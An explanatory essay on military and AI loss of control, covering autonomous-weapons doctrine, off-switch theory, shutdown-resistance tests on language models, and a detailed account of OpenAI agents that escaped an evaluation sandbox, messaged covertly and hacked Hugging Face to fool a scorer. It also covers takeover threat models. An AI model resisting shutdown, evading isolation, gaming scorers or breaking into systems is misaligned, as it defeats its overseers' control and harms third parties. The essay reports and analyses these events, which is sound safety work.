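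The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot in 2005. Its task force found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in this campaign Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force noted that some 60 Patriot units watching so many flights had millions of chances to make a mistake, so even a very rare failure could kill a friendly crew. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

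Such a machine can deserve less trust than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, which means it classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. In 41,000 flights, it will raise about four false alarms. If it also detects all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its 13 alarms will be false, and an operator who fires at every alarm will shoot down about four friendly aircraft.

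An operator who can overrule the machine still has good reasons to obey it. To overrule it, he needs evidence that it is wrong, but most of what he knows comes from the machine's own display. He has been trained to approve the shot, and if he vetoes one at a real missile, he and his colleagues may be dead within a minute. Telling him to pay more attention won't help much. He needs information from another source, and an army that won't punish him for waiting when waiting was sensible.

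Over-reliance was only one cause of the shootdowns. Better identification equipment might have saved the Tornado however much the battery's crew trusted their software, and the battery also had poor communications with other units. People can also trust machines too little. Before the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew might have held fire if they had trusted the computers more.

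So more automation can sometimes give people more control. NDTV reports that several targeting experts have suggested using software to check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a human to review. In Minab, that might have alerted someone to the school. The revised American doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. But under that doctrine AI is also expected to speed up operations, which would leave staff less time for oversight.

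### Why both sides may delegate too much

Two governments could understand all of this and still hand over more decisions to machines than either would like. For example, suppose countries A and B each choose whether to keep human approval for their weapons or delegate the decisions to machines. The table ranks each country's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's result first.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
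|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A does better by delegating (4 instead of 3), because its weapons will react faster than B's. If B delegates, A still does better by delegating (2 instead of 1), because otherwise its weapons will be slower. A therefore delegates whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reasons. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Warwick's two defence systems are in one if firing first really is an advantage and neither side can trust the other to wait.

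The result depends on the numbers, which several things could change, including *verification*. Suppose the countries choose again every year, and each keeps human approval until it catches the other delegating, then delegates permanently. A country that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, which is worthwhile only if its government cares less than half as much about each year as about the one before. However, the threat of retaliation works only if the other side notices the cheating, and a drone's software is so hard to inspect that a country might cheat for years.

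Slow attacks also weaken the case for delegating. If an attack takes hours to arrive, a side loses almost nothing by keeping human approval. The 4 falls towards 3 and the 1 rises towards 2, so even a slight advantage of human judgement, such as catching a few more mistakes, makes human approval the better choice.

Fear of accidents can have the same effect even when attacks are fast. Suppose we treat the numbers as amounts and not just a ranking, and each country expects accidents with its own machines to reduce the value of delegating by 1.5. Delegating is then worth 2.5 if the other side keeps human approval and 0.5 if it does not. Keeping human approval is worth 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so both countries keep it without a treaty. Any expected reduction above 1 would have the same result. But governments have to estimate the harm from accidents before they have had one, and officials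 in a hurry may guess too low.

American officials are in a hurry to adopt robotic weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed this up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the acting Army secretary has ordered the Army to speed up "autonomous fires", robotic combat vehicles and several other systems so that it can field them by the 2028 fiscal year.

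This is good evidence of competition in unmanned weapons, but weaker evidence that each side is pushing the other to remove human approval. The memo that Vincent obtained gives the new command the job of "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones, and cheap drones can do that even if a human approves every strike.

Some makers and armies have also limited what capable machines may do on their own. Anduril, an American arms company, sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks. In 2023 its chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision on each strike, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The payoff table suggests that such restraint will be hard to keep up against an enemy who abandons it, but so far not everyone has given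 it up.

### When robots make war cheaper

A group of machine-learning researchers thinks autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if they worked well and humans kept command of them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, assume for the sake of argument that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. Whether robots can meet that standard is a separate question. The argument then goes:

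1. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers, so an attacker loses fewer people.
2. Voters object less to a war in which few of their own soldiers die.
3. Governments therefore start wars more readily, or shoot at each other's machines in small clashes that may escalate.
4. A weaker country that cannot kill the invader's soldiers may attack its civilians instead.

Better engineering would make this worse, because the better the weapons are at replacing soldiers, the easier war becomes politically. The paper also warns that fewer people on the battlefield means fewer witnesses to war crimes. This loss of control is very different from the one Warwick describes, because leaders would have more control over the use of force, while soldiers, journalists and voters would have less.

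The obvious objection is that fewer dead soldiers is a good thing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that more frequent wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one, but they do not estimate how much more frequent wars would become. If robots cut the deaths in an average war by 80 per cent, wars would have to become five times as frequent to cancel the benefit. Their assumption about civilians matters because if the weapons save only the attacker's soldiers and civilian deaths per war stay the same, a much smaller increase in wars would be enough to raise total deaths.

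Restraint can also be easier when an attack destroys only a machine. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The decision might have been harder if a pilot had died. One case cannot show which effect is more common, but it does show that attacks on robots do not always lead to attacks on people.

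The paper's main recommendation is that armies should not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them. Part of the purpose is to keep soldiers at risk so that their government hesitates to use force. That may be a sensible restraint on a country choosing whether to invade, but it is much harder to ask of a smaller country that has been invaded and is running out of soldiers.

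Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear for their own field. If armies depend on machine learning, governments may treat its researchers as they once treated nuclear scientists, with travel restrictions, security clearances and censorship. The United States had already denied visas to some Chinese researchers and restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The paper argues that such controls would not keep autonomous weapons from spreading, because the weapons don't need advanced chips. Shield AI's V-BAT drone, for example, uses a processor rated at 100 trillion operations a second, far below the export limit, which was 4,800 trillion.

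This is a strong argument against chip controls as a way to stop small drones. But governments have other reasons to control advanced chips, such as fear of cyberattacks or of a rival's commercial lead, so they might impose many of the restrictions the paper warns about even if nobody built an autonomous weapon. The paper also advised researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in such weapons. By 2026 the Pentagon was using large language models in its targeting work, though people decided on the strikes.

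Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer that nobody had developed autonomous weapons, but they doubt that a complete ban could succeed. In their conference slides, they observe that the weapons governments agree to ban tend to be inhumane and also not very effective. They think autonomous weapons are already too useful to ban, so they ask for limits on how armies use them.

### Who chose the target?

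By late 2026, armies were using AI in a great many strikes, but public evidence of machines selecting their own targets was still limited to a few weapons. The cases below come mostly from Just Security. The account of the Zaporizhzhia strike comes from Common Dreams, which relayed reporting by The New York Times.

| Weapon or operation | Who chose the target | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
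| Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Humans picked the targets on their screens; the drones could continue if they lost the signal | Fairly detailed accounts |
| US strikes on Iran, 2026 | Software proposed targets and humans approved them | Official statements |
| Israel's Harpy, since the early 1990s | The machine, but only among enemy radars | Its design is well known |
| Turkey's Kargu-2 in Libya | Possibly the machine | A UN report suggested it; the maker disputes it |
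| Russia's V2U, from February 2025 | Reportedly the machine | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Reportedly the machine | Press reports |

The Harpy shows that machines could select targets before modern AI. Once launched, it searches an area for a radar signal and dives at the source. Radars are unusually easy to identify because they emit signals, and ordinary civilians seldom have them. The V2U can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets without a radio link, so it has to interpret images, which is much more likely to go wrong.

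Jamming probably explains more of the recent change in Ukraine than missile speed does. An operator cannot approve a strike if the enemy has cut the radio link, so an army must either accept that the drone will fail or let it finish the attack without the operator. In Operation Spiderweb, the drones attacked only targets that people had already picked. A drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target must either select one itself or return without attacking, which wastes a weapon.

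Human approval can also involve very little scrutiny. US forces used AI from Anthropic to help find and strike nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to The Washington Post, as relayed by Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. Many people worked on the strikes at once, and staff had presumably prepared some of the targets long before, so a person may have had more than 86 seconds to check each one. But examining so many targets carefully would take a very large staff. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human in the loop" increasingly means someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. Strikes approved that way are officially human-approved but in practice resemble the Patriot shootdowns.

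### What the US rules require

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. Under it, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a proposed autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials unless it is exempt.

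The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this about the earlier version, and an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the current one does not prohibit any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That is the Pentagon's account of its current practice, which the directive would allow it to change.

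The review may also restrict weapons less than it appears to. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of it in cases of "urgent military need", and in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the 2023 directive shows the department is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

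Some weapons avoid the review because they count as semi-autonomous, which means they attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives an example of how broadly this definition might apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the machines selected those targets.

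In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If agencies do this, suppliers will find it very difficult to insist on human approval when the Pentagon does not.

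Congress may put firmer requirements into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. These provisions address over-reliance and the off switch quite directly, because operators could intervene and investigators could find out why a machine chose a target. They would do less about competition, since the draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress could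 still drop or weaken any of these provisions before the bill becomes law.

To use a legal power to stop a weapon, people also have to be watching it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and those on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the investigators thought it unlikely to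 fill the others.

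## Is there evidence that machines would act against human control?

Armies can lose control of weapons that do exactly what their designers intended. Kevin Warwick also feared machines with aims of their own, and relied heavily on the idea that they would value their survival. Researchers who worry about a takeover today mostly use an argument that doesn't require a machine to love life, hate people or be conscious.

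### Why a machine might resist the off switch

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out this argument for any sufficiently advanced system that pursues a goal. In outline, it goes:

1. The system chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system is less likely to reach it after someone has switched it off, damaged it or given it a different goal.
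3. Money, electricity and computing power make most goals easier to reach.
4. So the system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers do something to prevent this.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". In an extreme example, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers.

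Resistance also helps a machine only if it is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a job, because there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it can disable the switch without anyone noticing, its chance rises to 100 per cent. But if its owners would notice half the time and scrap it, its chance falls to 50 per cent, and it does better to leave the switch alone. By this argument, we should expect resistance only from machines that can resist and expect to get away with it. If the argument is right, the good behaviour of a weak machine is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

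Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and others argued in 2015 that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. He and Omohundro agree that designers can determine whether a machine resists, but disagree about what happens if designers do nothing. Another critic, Mark Waser, argued that highly capable systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. Cooperation is often advantageous, but mainly when the other side is strong enough to reward it or punish its absence, and those rewards and punishments might not matter to a very powerful machine.

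### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley asked whether a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They imagined a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a particular human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

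Suppose the robot believes that the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the human knows which it is and vetoes only the bad action, the choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting for the human's decision, because a veto shows that the action was a bad one. A bolt of lightning could stop the robot just as effectively, but it wouldn't provide that information. The off switch therefore helps the robot reach its own goal.

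This reason disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts at once or waits for a perfect judge to decide, so it gains nothing by asking. If there is even a slight chance that the human will switch it off by mistake, it does better to bypass her.

Human error also affects what the robot does. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the action is worth. In the original example, waiting is then worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls below 0 when *e* is more than about 43 per cent. But acting at once is still worth −2, so the robot switches itself off rather than resisting.

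A robot resists human control only if it thinks its action is probably good. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7, while waiting for a human to decide has an expected value of 9 − 11*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. The robot therefore bypasses the human if *e* is above about 18 per cent, and waits if it is lower.

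| Robot's belief about the action | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 | Switch itself off |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | Act or wait |
| Certain of +10 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 9 | Act at once |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 10% | 7 | 0 | 7.9 | Wait |
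| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 30% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 | Act at once |

A robot is sometimes right to bypass human control. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. The danger is that a machine could wrongly treat competent adults like toddlers, or be certain of something false.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces the robot's value, more so when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another way to find out what the human wanted, it might disable its off switch, look for the answer and then decide for itself.

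Earlier calculations for fallible humans assumed that beliefs and errors followed bell-shaped or similarly convenient curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a general result for any pattern of beliefs and errors, in which the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A more serious limitation is that the robot in the game already aims at what is good for the human. If training has given a machine some other aim, such as getting a high score, a human veto is just an obstacle to that aim. The game shows how a machine could have a reason to accept correction, but not that any existing machine has one.

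### What happened when researchers tried to switch models off

Commercial language models don't work out the odds as this imaginary robot does, so researchers have tested how they respond to being shut down. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. The models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism, and some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite explicit instructions not to.

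The margin of error on that figure is about one percentage point, so it isn't a fluke from a few trials. But it is the highest figure and not a typical one, because models differed widely and their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Oddly, they were less likely to follow the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions developers normally use to set a model's rules, than when it appeared in the user's message.

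Palisade Research, which ran these tests, then tested a robot in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model controlled a physical robot dog, using its camera, and had the job of patrolling a room. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it.

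The demonstration shows that the behaviour can occur in a physical robot as well as in text on a screen. The body gave the model little extra power, though, because anyone in the room could presumably have picked up the robot dog or taken out its battery.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team disputed what the original tests meant. The team read the reasoning that one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote out as it worked, and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model no longer resisted shutdown.

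This is good evidence that Gemini was not trying to preserve itself for its own sake. It is much weaker evidence against Omohundro, because a machine that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is doing what his argument predicts. DeepMind's result suggests that people can prevent this with clear instructions if they see the conflict coming and say which instruction matters more. But people who assign a task don't usually list every way it might conflict with something else they want, and a model that needs to be told each time that it may be switched off has not learned the general rule.

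### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a language model that works through a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without Internet access.

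Some of the 898 exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, there were 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave one another messages and reach the Internet, and 93 per cent of the exercises they discussed were among those 198.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They used login details that people had left exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

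OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. A team noticed agents leaving messages in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an earlier test, but they advised letting it continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, before the people leading the response understood what the messages meant. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day led staff to the agents, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

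The agents clearly acted against human wishes, but this was a loss of control only in a limited sense. For 11 days OpenAI did not know what they were doing, but it could stop them once it found out.

### What the agents were after

METR looked for the agents' motives in their written reasoning. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for the exercises worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to work out the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and METR says the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

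The investigators had AI software label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or past attempts for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The accounts are compatible, since a record of another agent's attempt could serve both motives.

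Neither account describes a machine that wanted to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Even if he is right, the agent broke into a company's servers.

The incident supports Omohundro's claim about resources. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and information because these might help the group.

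The evidence on self-preservation, however, doesn't fit the popular picture of machines that cling to life. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. One noted that its own chances were probably close to nothing already and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Omohundro can explain this, because in his argument survival is only a means to a goal, and an agent may serve a shared goal better by giving up its own run.

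The agents often recognised that their actions were unauthorised, but this stopped only a few of them. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent treated as permission. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

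OpenAI traces much of this to training. It had unintentionally rewarded some models for cheating on earlier tasks, which made them more likely to cheat again. It had also trained models to work together using an official tool, and it believes that they extended this to channels it had not approved.

### How far to trust the two reports

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy wanted companies to allow the kind of access that official accident investigators have. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

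The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on the same model had carried out about 5 per cent of the attack, and an unreleased research model had carried out the rest. METR found that its AI assistants had made mistakes and described some of the agents' conduct too charitably. It saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but could not rule it out. The number of agents and messages is therefore more reliable than any statement about why the agents acted.

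OpenAI says its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when it repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. It also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging, but they are the company's own, and it designed the first test after it knew what had gone wrong.

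### From a break-in to a takeover

A group of machines would need much more than hacking skill to take over, including aims that last. The agents at OpenAI had the short-lived aim of passing a test, and each existed only for the length of its run. They partly made up for this by leaving notes. The agent that started the main message board gave its findings to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, but the agents built another within two days. The habit survived because the model had learned it in training.

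The agents were better at coordination than most people would have expected. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and introduced digital signatures to stop agents from impersonating one another. They were also often incompetent. They overwrote one another's work, one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to its plan, and many confidently believed false theories about why their computers kept restarting.

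The agents had few resources and depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack soon died down. To survive a shutdown by their owner, such agents would have to copy themselves to other machines and keep those running, presumably by paying for them or hijacking them. Neither report describes the agents doing this.

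Lack of physical means is the largest obstacle to a machine takeover. Robots still can't do most of what a cat does, and they rely on people to charge and repair them. The power stations and chip factories that all software depends on also need people, so a machine that got rid of humans in 2026 would soon stop working.

A takeover might not need robots, because software can pay, persuade or deceive people into acting for it. An AI system might also gain control of weapons that armies have already built, which is one reason to worry about how much armies delegate to AI. Even so, drones need people to fuel and arm them, and those people would have to keep cooperating for a long time without noticing or objecting.

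How unlikely these obstacles make a takeover depends on whether they are independent. As an illustration, if each of the four had an even chance of being overcome within some period, independently of the others, the chance of all four being overcome would be 1 in 16. If they could only be overcome together, the chance would be 1 in 2. An advance that made machines better planners might help overcome several at once. Much of the disagreement between experts is about how closely the obstacles are connected.

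### Where the experts disagree

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made modern AI possible, argued with colleagues in Science in 2024 that companies are competing to build systems that plan and act for themselves, although nobody knows how to ensure that such systems pursue the intended goals. They warned that a system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across many servers so that nobody could switch it off.

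The Hugging Face attack in July makes the first half of that argument more believable, since well-resourced developers did lose track of what their agents were doing, but it gives less support to the second half. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Bengio, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant ways. The agents in the July attack acted more autonomously and cooperated more than many readers would have expected in February, but this does not overturn the report's judgement.

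One of METR's investigators went further in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot" and says that its models are reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control. A company may exaggerate the power of its products, but companies don't normally advertise by admitting to a serious failure, as OpenAI did.

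LeCun, still a prominent sceptic, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world. He expects later systems to have a different design, with built-in limits on their behaviour. The July attack counts against his 2015 claim, since nobody had explicitly programmed the agents to resist restrictions. It does not refute his view of future designs, but he still has to show that a machine with built-in limits can be as useful as one without them.

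The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that language models are close to general intelligence, mainly because they make basic errors and reason unreliably. He is less reassuring than LeCun, because he argues that a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious harm. The agents at OpenAI fit his description well. They misunderstood the scorer they spent days trying to fool, and they broke into another company for no benefit.

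Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave perhaps the strongest sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. Businesses adopt technology slowly and test it on minor tasks first. A system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail at those tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They also expect ordinary precautions, such as monitoring and restricted access, to work even on very capable systems.

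OpenAI's repairs support Narayanan and Kapoor on precautions, since most are familiar security measures such as stronger isolation and closer monitoring. But the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer had a chance to try it on minor tasks and reject it. If dangerous behaviour can appear in a laboratory during testing, the gradual adoption they describe protects the public much less than they suppose, and much depends on how carefully a few companies watch their own experiments.

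## Would augmenting humans keep them in charge?

People who fear losing control of machines can try to restrain the machines or strengthen themselves, and Kevin Warwick has proposed both. According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines*, Warwick saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty" to prevent the futures he described. He also thought that the most intelligent party dominates, so another safeguard would be for humans to join with machines and share their intelligence. This is a form of *augmentation*, which means adding to human abilities with implants, drugs, genetic change or other technology.

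### A treaty or an implant

Merging with machines is meant for a world in which governments can't or won't stop dangerous machines from spreading, and a treaty makes sense only if they can. A treaty on intelligent machines would be at least as hard to police as one on autonomous weapons, while an implant requires only a willing patient and a surgeon. But a treaty that worked would protect everybody, including people who would never agree to brain surgery, and an implant directly helps only the person who has it. The two could also work together, since slowing down the machines would leave more time to improve humans.

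In later interviews Warwick, who had already begun to experiment on himself, hoped humans would merge with AI. He said on Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick* that ordinary humans could at best live as pets or in a zoo, and that the "only alternative" was to take the AI into oneself. He told OpenMind that once AI reached the human level it would "shoot ahead", because human intelligence improves slowly.

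### The chip that opened doors

In August 1998 a doctor put a glass capsule about 2.5 centimetres long under the skin of Warwick's left arm. It contained a radio-frequency identification tag, which sends an identifying signal to nearby antennas. When Warwick entered his department at Reading, a computer detected the tag and said "Hello" through a voice box. It also opened his laboratory door and switched on the lights as he approached. In *Cyborg 1.0*, an article for Wired, Warwick (2000) called being born human "an accident of fate" and said people could change it.

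He wore the capsule in his arm for nine days. He had some reason to worry about leaving it there, because a similar one had exploded when his team tried to sterilise it in boiling water.

According to Boran's *Where man and machine will meet*, Warwick agreed with his critics that a card or badge could have done the same job as his implanted tag, but replied that the aim was to send signals from inside the body. The signals had nothing to do with his nervous system, though, and the tag would have opened the door whatever he was thinking.

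### A hundred electrodes in an arm

The 2002 experiment was much more ambitious. In a two-hour operation, surgeons fired an array of 100 electrodes, four millimetres square, into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, which carries signals to and from the hand. The only published reports of the array's use in nerves concerned chickens, and the surgeons practised on supermarket meat. One warned Warwick that he could lose the use of his hand. Warwick (2007) explained that he had used a nerve in his arm because it was a little safer than using his brain.

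The electrodes could both record signals and deliver small pulses of current, so the team was able to connect him to a robot hand in a loop:

1. Warwick moved his own hand, and the electrodes picked up the nerve signals.
2. A computer decoded the signals and told the robot hand to move.
3. Sensors on the robot hand measured how hard it was gripping and whether the object was slipping.
4. The computer turned these measurements into pulses in his nerve, with more pulses for a tighter grip.

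*The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Warwick could apply a suitable force to an object with a robotic hand while blindfolded. He also controlled the hand in Reading over the Internet from New York. In other tests, he steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand, and judged distances while blindfolded using pulses from an ultrasonic sensor. It took him six weeks to recognise the pulses reliably.

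The study ran from 14 March to 18 June. The team removed the array because the connection through his skin was wearing out. They found no infection and no measurable lasting harm.

### Three pulses from Irena

Warwick's wife, Irena, joined the experiment for one afternoon, with three wires running into her arm just above the wrist. According to *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002), when she moved a finger or clenched her fist, an electrode detected the impulses in her nerve. A computer decoded them and sent a signal over the Internet to a second computer, which radioed it to the equipment on her husband's arm. He felt a tingle like a mild electric shock. He told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* that if she moved her hand three times, he received three pulses.

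Warwick later called this the first purely electronic communication "from brain to brain". According to Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014), Giulio Ruffini, who worked on a later brain-to-brain experiment, disagreed because the signals had travelled through nerves outside the brain, with the hand as an intermediary. *Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004) more modestly described the link as a first step towards thought communication, which would require implants in the central nervous system. Ruffini's own experiment avoided the hand but sent only two bits a minute, so one word took 70 minutes, according to Lab Online's *A meeting of the minds*.

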